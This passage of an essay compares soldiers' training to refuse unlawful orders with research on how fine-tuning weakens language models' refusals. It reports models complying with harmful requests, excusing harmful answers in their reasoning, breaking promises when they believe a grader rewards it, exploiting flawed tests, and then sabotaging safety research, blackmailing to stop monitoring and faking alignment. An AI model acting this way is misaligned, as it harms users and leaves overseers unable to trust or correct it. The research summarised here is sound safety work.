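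Soldiers don't need advanced legal training to see that an order to kill prisoners is wrong. Tricoche and colleagues cite the Brereton Report (2020) on Australian forces in Afghanistan, which described incidents in which junior soldiers received orders to execute prisoners as a "blooding" ritual.

Other orders are harder to judge. *Ethics, Combat, and a Soldier's Decision to Kill* (Wead, 2015) describes an 18-year-old private in Iraq who is about to deliver supplies by road. His commander orders him not to stop for anything, even children, because the enemy uses them to halt vehicles. The order has a serious military purpose, but obeying it may mean running over a child. A rule about manifestly unlawful orders does not help him much, and he will have little time to think once he sees the children.

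The wording of an order can also obscure what it permits. Zust and Krauss (2019), in *Force Protection from Moral Injury*, describe a Marine platoon in Iraq that received an order declaring everyone at its objective hostile. The Marines wounded two unarmed shepherd boys. The platoon leader had the boys treated and evacuated, then told his men that he had failed them by letting the order stand. He came to see the order as immoral and regretted not asking for clarification. Asking would have been much easier than refusing outright, and it might have protected the boys.

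*Compromised Conscience*, a review of moral injury in emergency workers, calls Western military ethics training ineffective because it concentrates on theory and regulations. It cites a survey of American forces in Iraq in which more than 28% of soldiers and 31% of marines had faced ethical situations they did not know how to handle, despite their training. The survey shows that the training left gaps, but not that it had no effect, because there is no figure for untrained troops. In the brigade that Warner and colleagues studied, the share who had faced situations they did not know how to handle fell from 30% to 11% after the discussions, although the possible difference in combat affects this comparison too.

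In *The Roots of Restraint in War* (2018), a study of how armies and other armed groups shape their members' behaviour, the International Committee of the Red Cross similarly found that teaching the law alone influences fighters less than linking the law to the values behind it. On this view, a soldier is more likely to spare a prisoner if his unit thinks killing prisoners is beneath them than if he has only learned which treaty forbids it.

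Soldiers also learn when to trust their superiors, which affects how readily they question orders. In *Renewed Moral Ownership*, a paper for a US Army ethics symposium, Garlock (2026) argues that soldiers should begin by assuming the authorities have good reasons for sending them to fight. Soldiers seldom know all the facts behind a decision to use force, and Garlock thinks this trust will protect them from moral injury. But he holds them fully responsible for how they fight.

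The distinction is reasonable, since a private can judge whether a prisoner is unarmed much better than whether a war is just. But Garlock extends the trust to military commanders. He wants soldiers to presume that their commanders' orders are legal and ethical unless there is clear evidence to the contrary. In effect, this sets a high threshold for refusal, which would do little harm with an order to execute prisoners, where the evidence is obvious, but could lead soldiers to accept an order like the one the Marine platoon received.

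### Moral review after a drill

Zust and Krauss doubt that lectures can prepare soldiers for such decisions. They cite research suggesting that people usually judge moral questions by intuition and use formal principles to justify the judgement afterwards. Because intuitions come from experience, Zust and Krauss want leaders to build moral questions into the drills that soldiers already practise.

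Their example is a live-fire exercise in which a platoon advanced on an objective. The soldiers hit the enemy targets and left the civilian targets alone, but they also killed a jackrabbit that had hopped onto the range. After the usual technical review, the commander asked them to explain why they had been unable to hold their fire. The rabbit was alive and unarmed, and the soldiers were in no danger.

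The soldiers had passed the range's test of whether they could obey a rule about which targets to shoot, but the rule did not cover the rabbit. The commander's questions made them examine a decision they may not have noticed making, without slowing the drill. This might help prevent a bypass. Kilner also wants leaders to discuss killing with their soldiers, but to justify it, whereas this commander asked why the soldiers had killed something they had no need to kill.

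Zust and Krauss give no evidence that the platoon behaved differently afterwards. Some soldiers may have shot the rabbit for fun, in which case the exercise is weak evidence about reflexes. Others may have learned only that their commander disliked the shooting. A better test would take platoons that had such reviews and platoons that had only technical ones, put both through a new exercise with different surprises, and compare their behavior.

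Thompson and Jetly (2014), in *Battlefield ethics training*, discuss how to put ethical problems into demanding field exercises. One proposal they describe uses deliberately ambiguous scenarios, so that soldiers have to notice the moral problem, work out how far they are responsible and consider several responses. Tricoche and colleagues point out that soldiers learn that they must refuse unlawful orders but hear little about why refusing is so difficult. They recommend combining legal instruction with practical exercises in disobedience.

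Such an exercise could include an order from a real superior to fire on people who had surrendered. It would also need lawful orders that look questionable at first, such as an order to fire on an armed man in civilian clothes. Otherwise, soldiers could pass the exercise by refusing any unusual order.

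## How training for compliance changes a language model's refusals

None of the military studies trained matched groups of soldiers differently and then ordered both groups to do something wrong. Researchers can run that experiment on language models by training a copy of a model further and giving both versions the same harmful requests. The copy often refuses fewer of these requests than the original, even when its new training contained nothing harmful, but there are clear exceptions.

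### Why refusals can weaken by accident

A model uses the same *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts, to solve an equation and to decline a request for a bomb. An adjustment that helps with equations can therefore also change how readily the model declines. Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the weights to make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

L = −Σ log p(answer | request)

The sum runs over the new examples, and p is the probability the model gives to each sample answer. If none of the answers is a refusal, the loss does not rise when the model stops refusing. Each example also shows a request followed by help, so they all push the model toward helping.

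Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, showed the effect in two models that are now long out of date, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat. They gave each model 330 harmful instructions before and after fine-tuning, and GPT-4 scored the harmfulness of the replies from 1 to 5. The table gives the share of replies that received the most harmful score.

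| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (ordinary instructions) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (ordinary instructions) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |
| Ten examples of total obedience | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 72.1% |

The ten examples come closest to training for reflexive compliance. In some, the model describes itself as absolutely obedient, and in the rest it carries out harmless requests, such as writing something funny about cats. Like parade-ground drill, the examples contain no wrongful orders, but the models trained on them obeyed most of the wrongful orders in the test.

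The researchers included an instruction to be obedient in that test. The instruction had not worked on the original models, so the training made the difference, but the fine-tuned models might have refused more without the instruction. The last row gives the worst result from several lengths of training. After three passes through the examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate was only 7.3%.

Qi and colleagues suggest two reasons why training on ordinary instructions weakens a model's refusals. The model may forget its earlier training, or the goals of being helpful and being harmless may conflict. All 330 test instructions were harmful, so the percentages can't show whether the model also refused fewer harmless ones.

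### Refusals that depend on the first few words

Some of these refusals were fragile because the original training had changed the model so little. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared chat models with their base models. Llama-2-7b-Chat opened 96.1% of its replies to harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base model, which had received no refusal training, gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the same instructions. When the researchers began its replies with the first few words of a refusal, that figure dropped to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. Since the base model could already continue a refusal, training only had to change how its replies began.

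The researchers then measured how much the two models' predictions differed at each token of harmful answers. The difference was large for the first few tokens and small after that. Refusal training therefore did little to discourage a harmful answer once it had begun.

Neither stage of training does much to teach a model to stop once it has begun a harmful answer. The sample refusals that people write decline immediately, rather than starting to help and then stopping. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely produces a harmful opening, so the reward rarely penalises what comes after one.

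Fine-tuning can then undo the refusals by changing only the opening of the model's replies. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat on harmful examples, its predictions for the first few tokens changed most, and the share of harmful replies rose from 1.5% to 87.9% after six updates to its weights. They think the same weakness helps explain why fine-tuning on harmless data also weakens refusals. This is plausible because answers in ordinary instruction data rarely open with "I cannot".

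More recent work shows the same weakness. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) found in three models that, between the 20th and 100th tokens of a reply, standard preference training suppressed unsafe text only about a third as strongly as a method that reached deeper into the reply. Models that reason in writing before they answer may be different. In four such models, according to *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025), the decision to refuse could come at any point in the reasoning.

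### Training on harmless tasks

Fine-tuning a model on school mathematics is a good test of accidental damage to its refusals, because the material has almost nothing to do with harm. Heimann and Jacob (2026), in *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, on GSM8K, a standard set of school maths problems. Its accuracy rose from 58.2% to 68.4%. They measured refusals of both harmful and harmless requests, which few of these studies do, so we can calculate d′ and c from their results.

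| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Harmful requests refused (H) | Harmless requests refused (F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before maths training | 95.5% | 19.8% | 2.54 | −0.42 |
| After maths training | 81.0% | 7.3% | 2.33 | 0.29 |

The model answered far more of the harmless requests it used to refuse, but it also answered more than four times as many harmful ones. Most of the drop in refusals of harmful requests came from a higher threshold for refusing. If the model's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones (d′) had stayed at 2.54 while false refusals fell to 7.3%, it would have refused about 86% of harmful requests. It refused 81%, so the higher threshold accounts for roughly nine points of the drop and poorer discrimination for five.

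Heimann and Jacob put more emphasis on discrimination, which they measure as H minus F. This difference fell from 75.7 to 73.7 points, but it can change when only the threshold moves, so it is a less reliable measure of discrimination than d′.

True and false refusals may move together partly because of how models learn to refuse. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) argues that refusal training teaches models to refuse in response to harmless wording that appears in harmful examples, as well as to the harm itself. A model might learn to refuse at the word "kill", whether the user wants to kill a neighbour or a computer program. But maths problems seldom contain such words, so Qwen's fall in false refusals looks more like a general shift towards answering.

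The same maths problems reduced refusals much less in another small model, Meta's Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. It still refused 97.8% of harmful requests after training on them, compared with 49.6% after Heimann and Jacob trained it on Alpaca with the same method. But *RefusalGuard* (2026) found that training on GSM8K maths problems substantially weakened safety in the larger Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and in Google's Gemma-2-2B, though less than training on harmful examples did.

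### Training to reason

Developers train reasoning models to work through problems in writing, usually on maths and programming tasks. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) compared a range of these models with the versions they started from, using 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT test. The starting models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of the requests, while the reasoning models did so for between 60% and 95%.

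The models came from several families and ranged from 0.6 billion to 32 billion weights. Some learned by imitating worked solutions, some by reinforcement learning alone, and others by both. One series, s1.1, was trained on only 1,000 examples of science questions and puzzles.

Between a fifth and three-fifths of the harmful answers followed reasoning in which the model made an excuse for answering. For example, a model asked how to steal customers' credit card details supposed that the user was a security professional testing a shop's defences. Yong and Bach found none of the usual phrases for such excuses, such as "maybe the user" or "hypothetical", in the s1.1 training data.

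The excuses may partly result from a tendency to comply that is present before the model starts reasoning. In the smaller s1.1 model, internal activity at the end of the request leaned towards complying. The same measure leaned towards refusing in the model s1.1 was trained from. This fits a higher threshold for refusing, especially as the models could still label the requests unsafe when asked.

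These percentages are not comparable with those from 2023. Qi and colleagues counted only replies with the worst score on a five-point scale, whereas Yong and Bach counted any reply that scored 2 or higher, so some of their harmful answers may be fairly mild. But they used the same threshold for the starting models, so the lower threshold does not explain the increase.

The effect of reasoning training on false refusals is less clear. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) found that the reasoning model R1-Distill-Qwen-7B refused only 1.6% of harmless prompts, but there is no matching figure from before its reasoning training. After safety training, refusals of both kinds again moved in the same direction. Two training methods each made the model refuse the most direct harmful requests every time, and they raised its false refusals to 36.4% and 41.2%.

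The main evidence on the other side comes from reinforcement learning that rewards results a program can check, such as a correct answer to a maths problem. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports that this kind of training on maths and code maintained or improved safety on five sets of harmful prompts.

They also offer a mathematical explanation. Suppose that a model can respond to a request along several lines. Let s be the chance that a line is safe and g the chance that it earns the reward. Training raises the reward but also penalises the model for straying from its starting behaviour, and β is the strength of that penalty. The best solution multiplies the probability of each line by w = exp(g/β) and rescales the results to add up to one. The expected safety of the response then changes by

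Cov(s, w) / E[w]

where the covariance and the average are over the starting model's responses. If safe lines are no more or less likely to earn the reward than unsafe ones, the covariance is zero and safety stays the same. That holds for a harmful request on which no response could earn a maths reward.

The proof assumes that the response to each request can be adjusted separately. In a real model, training on maths problems changes the weights that also produce the response to a request for help building a bomb, so the proof leaves out the main reason to expect accidental damage.

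The experiments don't show whether reinforcement learning on harmless problems is safer than imitation. Six models in the comparison were trained with checkable rewards, but three of them started from versions without instruction training, which probably had few refusals to lose. Yong and Bach found high rates of harmful answers in models whose reasoning training was reinforcement learning alone. The two studies are hard to compare because they used different models, prompts and ways of scoring harm.

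### Training to act

An AI agent is a model that acts through tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code. Models refuse less in this role even before any special training for it. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models refused harmful tasks less often when they had tools, and even less often when they were instructed to act through those tools.

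A model can refuse a request in writing and still carry it out. In *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), 33.6% of the models' harmful tool calls came with a genuine refusal in the same turn. A model that does both has not shown moral restraint, so a study of agents has to count their actions.

In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on harmless demonstrations of web browsing or programming. They then gave the models harmful tasks and counted how often the models completed them and how often they refused.

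| Model and type of task | Harmful tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, web | 23.8% → 61.9% | 31.8% → 7.9% |
| GLM-4-9B, web | 27.0% → 54.0% | 3.2% → 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, web | 14.3% → 57.1% | 3.2% → 12.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, code | 43.4% → 66.1% | 15.2% → 2.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, code | 63.3% → 72.4% | 13.7% → 1.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, code | 58.3% → 86.0% | 6.0% → 3.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini, code | 30.1% → 42.0% | 40.1% → 37.0% |
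| Gemini-2.0-flash, code | 50.2% → 77.8% | 19.9% → 3.2% |

Every model completed more harmful tasks after the training, but not always because it refused less. Before fine-tuning, Qwen failed more than 80% of the harmful web tasks without refusing them, and it failed 97% of the harmless ones. Fine-tuning made it better at both kinds of task. Its refusals also rose, but the percentages imply that there were only 63 web tasks, so the increase was from two refusals to eight.

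Llama's web results are better evidence of erosion, because its refusals fell by three-quarters. Before the training, all of its refusals on these tasks began with "I cannot". Afterwards, it gave a much higher probability to openings that started the task, as the work on shallow refusals would predict. GPT-4o-mini kept nearly all of its refusals. The study did not count refusals of harmless tasks separately, so the results don't show whether the models became better or worse at telling harmful tasks from harmless ones.

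Reinforcement learning can make an agent's refusals easier to get around even if it leaves them intact in ordinary use. Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, trained Qwen and Llama models to answer harmless factual questions by searching, rewarding correct answers. The trained models scored about as well as the original models on refusing harmful requests. They often turned the request into a safe search, such as looking up the legal consequences of money laundering instead of how to do it.

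The difference appeared when a model began by searching, before it could refuse. The original models still tended to search for something safe. The trained models sent a series of harmful searches, which scored up to about 70% lower on safety than the original models' searches. This score fell during training as accuracy on the harmless questions rose. Yang and colleagues explain that the reward favours searches that closely match the question. This helps with factual questions but produces harmful searches when the request is harmful.

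### Training to satisfy a grader

Refusals weakened as a side effect in these experiments, but *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) describes reinforcement learning that directly rewarded OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b for answering harmful requests in one format and penalised it for answering them in any other. Halfway through training, the model gave harmful answers to 82% of the requests in the rewarded format. Versions that had earlier been trained in good character reached only 60% by then, but they had caught up by the end. In 92% of these versions' harmful answers, the reasoning included an argument that the rules didn't apply, such as that a homemade blade was "just a small weapon".

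No careful developer would reward this on purpose, but a subtler risk is that a model learns to pursue the reward itself. In reinforcement learning, a *grader* scores the model's outputs, and a model can score well either by doing what its developers intend or by working out what the grader rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call the second approach reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. The two approaches usually produce identical behaviour, because graders mostly reward what developers intend.

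Researchers from OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research tested whether a model follows its grader or OpenAI's leadership by changing what it believed about each. They took four versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive points in one reinforcement learning run and trained copies of each on invented articles and memos. For one copy, the documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs while the leadership demanded honesty. For another, they said the reverse. If a model breaks a promise more often when it thinks the grader would approve, it is following the grader rather than the leadership.

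In the main honesty test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but then needed that tool to finish a programming task.

| Share of runs in which o3 broke its promise | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early version | 40% | 24% |
| Late version | 87% | 9% |

The effect of the grader's supposed preference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points between the two versions. The change was similar in a second test, in which the model could falsify figures in a report.

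Højmark and colleagues also used documents about matters of taste, such as whether to put text in single or double quotation marks, to check whether later versions might simply have absorbed the invented documents better. On average over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and European law. The results changed much less when the documents set two of the other parties against each other, although better absorption should have affected both kinds of conflict. The trend was clear in two of the four main sets of tasks, but weaker and mixed in the other two.

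The o3 versions had received no safety training, so they differed from the model the public used. The researchers also didn't test whether the models would refuse a user's harmful request. The result is still relevant to moral restraint, because a model that keeps its promise only when it thinks the grader wants honesty resembles a soldier who spares prisoners only while an inspector is watching. Such a model could refuse every harmful request in a safety test and comply once it believed the grader's preferences had changed.

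### Why some models keep their refusals

Refusals survived training in a model from the company EdgeRunner AI. In *EdgeRunner 20B*, FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b on 1.6 million questions and answers from military documents and websites. The resulting model matched or beat OpenAI's much larger GPT-5 on most of their military tests and lost little general ability.

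EdgeRunner 20B also continued to refuse queries. In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) tested it on 221 queries, written by US Army veterans, that a model might treat as unsafe. It refused 96.7% of them, compared with 97.0% for gpt-oss-20b, a difference of less than one query. The researchers consider the queries legitimate, so these are false refusals, which the company did not want.

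A change might be hard to see in rates this close to 100%, but the same researchers also tested 1,500 AI-written variations on the queries. EdgeRunner 20B refused 77.4% of these and gpt-oss-20b refused 78.5%. If the military training had lowered z(F) by as much as maths training did in Qwen2.5-3B, the rate would have fallen from 78.5% to about 57%, so the threshold evidently barely moved. Neither set of queries measures refusals of wrongful requests, but it would be surprising if those had collapsed while false refusals barely changed, since the two often move together.

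Training can weaken the refusals of the starting model, gpt-oss-20b, which also learned to give harmful answers when it was rewarded for them. What the new training rewards therefore seems to matter more than the amount of training. Ten examples of obedience did far more damage to older models than 1.6 million military records did to gpt-oss-20b. The records taught facts, whereas the obedience examples taught a general way of responding to orders. Llama-3.2-3B fits the same pattern. It kept its refusals after training on maths problems but lost about half of them after training on Alpaca, which covers many kinds of requests.

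The size of each adjustment to the weights probably matters too. It depends on the learning rate and the batch size, which is the number of examples averaged for each adjustment. When Qi and colleagues varied both on Alpaca, higher learning rates and smaller batches generally led to more harmful replies. FitzGerald and colleagues, who developed EdgeRunner, found that training worked best with a very low learning rate, at most a twentieth of the standard rate that Qi and colleagues used for Llama, and more than a thousand records in each batch. Small batches had disturbed the model's reasoning. These settings may also have protected the model's refusals, but FitzGerald and colleagues chose them for accuracy, not to test this.

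Some of the variation comes from the starting models. Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B are about the same size and were trained on the same maths problems, yet only Qwen lost many refusals. Perhaps Llama's original refusal training was more thorough, but nothing in the results shows this. Most of these experiments used small open models, and the strongest current models may respond differently.

Refusals are more likely to survive if the new training includes examples of refusal. Olmo 3's training included safety examples, for instance, and the small version that Latif and colleagues tested still gave few unsafe answers at the end. Most of the experiments on accidental damage used data with no refusals, which is realistic for people who adapt a finished model to a new job. Hahm and colleagues point out that the usual datasets for training AI agents consist of successful demonstrations of harmless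 tasks, so the model never sees an instruction it should refuse.

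## Whether a model that complies still recognises the harm

When further training makes a model answer harmful requests, it may have lost the ability to recognise the harm, or it may still recognise the harm and help anyway, which would be a bypass. In soldiers, the main evidence of a bypass is the guilt some veterans feel long after a killing, but researchers can examine a model at the moment it complies.

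### Testing for a bypass

The most direct test is to ask a model to judge a request it has just fulfilled. For example, the reasoning models Yong and Bach tested answered most harmful requests but could still label them unsafe. The result may depend on how the researcher asks, since a model might defend its earlier answer in the same conversation. The verdict is also an output, which training can change separately from the rest of the model's behaviour.

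Researchers can also look inside the model for the judgement that a request is harmful. At each layer, a model turns every token into a long list of numbers, its activations. Subtracting the average activations for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones gives a *direction* that points from harmless to harmful. A request's position along this direction indicates how strongly the model represents the request as harmful. Researchers can test whether the direction affects what the model does by adding a multiple of the difference to the activations while the model runs, which they call *steering*.

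Another test is to retrain the model on a few examples of refusing to help with weapons and see whether it also starts refusing to help with fraud again. It should if it still recognises harm; otherwise, it should need examples of each. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) applied similar logic to restoring harmful replies rather than refusals. The researchers pruned the weights that models use to produce harmful replies, then partly restored those replies by fine-tuning on 30 harmful examples. They conclude that pruning had left the underlying knowledge in place. A test of restored refusals would also need to include harmless requests, in case the retrained model refuses everything.

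### Separate signals for harm and refusal

The best-known evidence for a bypass in models comes from *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers compared a model's activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the end of the whole prompt, a few formatting tokens later. They chose these points because removing the formatting tokens made models refuse far fewer harmful instructions.

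At the end of the instruction, the activations grouped requests by how harmful they were, so a harmful request that the model accepted looked like the harmful requests it refused. By the end of the prompt, the activations grouped requests by the model's response, and the same accepted request looked like a harmless one. In Llama 2, the directions for harm and refusal had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no overlap.

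Zhao and colleagues then used steering to test what each direction does. They gave models a request, such as one to make a cake, followed by a question about whether it could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". Steering along the harm direction changed the model's answer about harmless requests from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

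The result for the refusal direction is weaker evidence than the result for the harm direction. In a forum discussion of *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, a reader asked whether answering "No" to the question really counts as refusing. The researchers replied that the refusal direction may work at a shallow level, by prompting words such as "No" and "Sorry". If so, a model steered along it would answer "No" about the cake however it judged the request. Steering along the harm direction pushed models towards "Certainly", a word of agreement, so that direction can't just be another way of triggering refusals.

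Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions, and found that this barely changed the harm signal. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, tested the same idea on three models that write code. They fine-tuned each on 300 harmful instructions with answers, then trained simple classifiers to tell harmful from harmless requests using the models' activations. In the late layers, the classifiers had an AUC above 0.97, meaning they rated a random harmful request as more harmful than a random harmless one over 97% of the time (a d′ of about 2.7). Yet in a separate test, the models complied with 97.0% to 98.5% of harmful requests.

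Tian and colleagues trained new classifiers for each version of a model, so their results show that the information was still present, but not that the model used it as before. A classifier may also detect vocabulary rather than harm, since requests about cyberattacks may contain different words from harmless ones. The steering experiments are better evidence that a model has something like a judgement of harm, because changing the signal changed the verdict. But those experiments used ordinary chat models, which had not been trained to comply with harmful requests.

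A model may produce harmful content even when it is very likely to begin by refusing. Tian and colleagues fine-tuned one model on harmful code, then examined 32 harmful requests to which it was at least 90% likely to begin with a refusal. It went on to produce harmful content for 22 of them.

A model may also register the harm only once it has begun to help. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found separate directions for harm and refusal in five families of models. When users disguised harmful requests, some disguises weakened the refusal signal, some weakened the harm signal, and others weakened both. The harm signal rose again as the model wrote its harmful reply, though less strongly for one kind of disguise. Chua and colleagues interpret this as the model knowing what it is producing. But they derived the signal by comparing harmful replies with harmless ones, so it may only reflect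 the subject of the text.

These tests all examine whether a model recognises harm, but a bypass depends on whether it judges the act wrong. A soldier knows that his shot may kill even when he thinks it justified. Similarly, a model could represent a request as dangerous and still treat it as acceptable, as when Yong and Bach's models assumed that a would-be thief was a security professional. That would be closer to a raised threshold than to a bypass. There is strong evidence that a model trained to comply can still distinguish harmful requests, but weaker evidence that it still judges it wrong to help with them.

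### Misconduct that nobody asked for

In those experiments, users asked for something harmful, but training can also make a model misbehave when they haven't. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on coding tasks in which the assistant wrote insecure code without warning the user. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*.

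Misaligned answers were less common than the best-known figure suggests. The model gave them 20% of the time on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had selected afterwards because the answers were interesting. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) points out that the rate was 6% on the 48 questions they had chosen in advance. The same paper compares models trained on insecure code with models trained on secure code, using unfinished sentences that do not invite a harmful ending. DeepSeek-V3.1 completed one of them with "end the friendship" after training on secure code, and with "track them down and confront them with a gun" after training on insecure code.

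Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) distinguish emergent misalignment from a loss of refusals in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. A model that has only lost its refusals does harmful things when asked, while an emergently misaligned one misbehaves on matters far from its training. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment and measured eight kinds of misconduct, such as deception and hostility to humans. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained control models on the same prompts with good answers. These controls showed almost no emergent misalignment, so the bad answers caused it rather than fine-tuning itself.

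Learning to cheat can have a similar effect. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of models that learned to exploit flaws in their programming tasks during reinforcement learning. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports that these models went on to sabotage safety research, reason about harmful goals and pretend to be aligned.

Jose and Stastny reproduced the effect in Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. They trained it on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, so that an honest solution would fail, and hinted at ways to cheat, such as ending the program before the tests ran. In later scenarios, the model could blackmail someone to stop a new monitoring system, or frame a colleague for breaking financial rules. Misconduct rose only in the runs that learned to cheat. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable largely prevented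 the rise.

They also tried to change the model's view of cheating before it learned to cheat, by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented cheating as a useful way to find flaws. The model then spoke well of cheating, even when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on a combined measure of misalignment, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for cheating models that had not seen the documents. The model's stated opinion did not reliably predict how cheating would affect it, which is a reason for caution about tests that rely on asking a model for its judgement.

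### A shift in character

One explanation is that these models take on a different character. A language model learns from its pretraining text to imitate many kinds of people, and developers then train it to answer as a helpful assistant. A careless or malicious person might write insecure code and give no warning, so training a model on such code could make it more likely to answer as that sort of person on every subject.

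Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found evidence for this in GPT-4o. They split its activations into about 2.1 million features, each responding to a particular kind of text, and looked for those that became more active after training on bad advice. One of the most influential features responded to quotations from morally dubious characters, such as war criminals and fictional villains. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it reduced misconduct in the fine-tuned models. When OpenAI trained a reasoning model to write insecure code, the model's written reasoning sometimes referred to a "bad boy persona".

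The ordinary assistant character also weakens. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reported that training on bad advice suppressed features associated with explaining and giving sensible advice. Strengthening only one of these features brought misaligned answers below 1% in all the misaligned models tested. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reported such features in Google's open models Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 too. Training on web texts linked to such features did not produce coherent misalignment, but training on questions and answers generated from those texts did. This fits the idea that the character already exists after pretraining and that fine-tuning attaches it to the assistant.

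It is still unclear why a model trained to behave badly on one topic also behaves badly on others. Soligo et al. (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, showed that a model can learn to misbehave only on the trained topic if researchers add a suitable penalty to the training. But general misalignment fits the training data better and is more robust to small disturbances to the model. Domingues and colleagues consider the cause unsettled. Some explanations stress the intention implied by the training data, others stress the training process itself, and researchers have tested them on different models and data.

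A shift in character would be a deeper change than a bypass, but it can be easy to reverse. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) reports that training on 120 examples of secure code brought a GPT-4o trained on insecure code back to 0% misalignment. This suggests that the assistant character had survived. However, OpenAI measured misaligned answers to open-ended questions, so the result does not show whether refusals were restored.

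Dubiński and colleagues found that such recoveries can be incomplete. They trained models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest conversation. The models could pass the usual tests but still misbehave when a prompt contained cues from the coding tasks. Mixing good and bad examples had the same drawback. After training on a mixture with 20% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the usual questions less than 0.4% of the time, but 22.3% of the time when asked to format its answer as Python code. If a few examples seem to restore a model's refusals, researchers would need to check for such hidden failures before concluding that its judgement had been intact all along.

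### Obedience without wrongdoing

The training that caused these shifts consisted of bad behaviour. Compliance training need not contain any, so it might leave the model's character alone.

OpenAI's "helpful-only" version of GPT-4o is close to a test of whether a model that complies still recognises the harm. Developers removed refusals and safety-related requests from its training examples, then rewarded it for answering every query. Wang and colleagues gave it the same questions as their other models, and 7% of its answers counted as misaligned. These answers came from a few narrow areas and included suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user, but Wang and colleagues found no general misalignment.

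A second piece of evidence is a variation on the insecure-code experiment in which the assistant wrote insecure code at the request of users who wanted it for educational purposes. Betley and colleagues found no emergent misalignment in models trained this way. Misalignment seems to depend on whether the behaviour implies bad intent, which obeying a reasonable request does not. But Dubiński and colleagues later found that GPT-4.1 trained this way was misaligned when questions contained cues from the training, so the legitimate purpose did not protect it completely.

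Jose and Stastny describe a 2026 study by Khursheed and colleagues that tried to reduce emergent misalignment from helpful-only training, which suggests that training in obedience can also cause such misalignment. Obedience may also make a model easier to corrupt. When Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward bad advice, helpful-only versions of o3-mini became substantially more misaligned than versions with safety training. They found no such difference when they used supervised fine-tuning on GPT-4o.

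Helpful-only training doesn't fully separate obedience from wrongdoing, because a model rewarded for answering everything may be rewarded for some harmful answers. The ten examples of total obedience that Qi and colleagues used separate them better, but they tested the resulting models only on harmful instructions, which can't reveal a change of character. Giving such a model the open-ended questions from the emergent misalignment studies would be a better test. The evidence that obedience training weakens refusals is currently much stronger than the evidence that it worsens a model's character.

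### Refusing to help with unjust rules

Conversely, a model can refuse a request that it does not represent as harmful. Zhao and colleagues found that when a model refused harmless requests, its activations at the end of the instruction resembled those for other harmless requests.

*Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) studies harder cases, in which users want to break a rule that is unjust, absurd or illegitimate, or where there is a good reason for an exception. In one case, a journalist faces censorship by an authoritarian government. In others, the rules come from landlords, employers, schools and military commanders.

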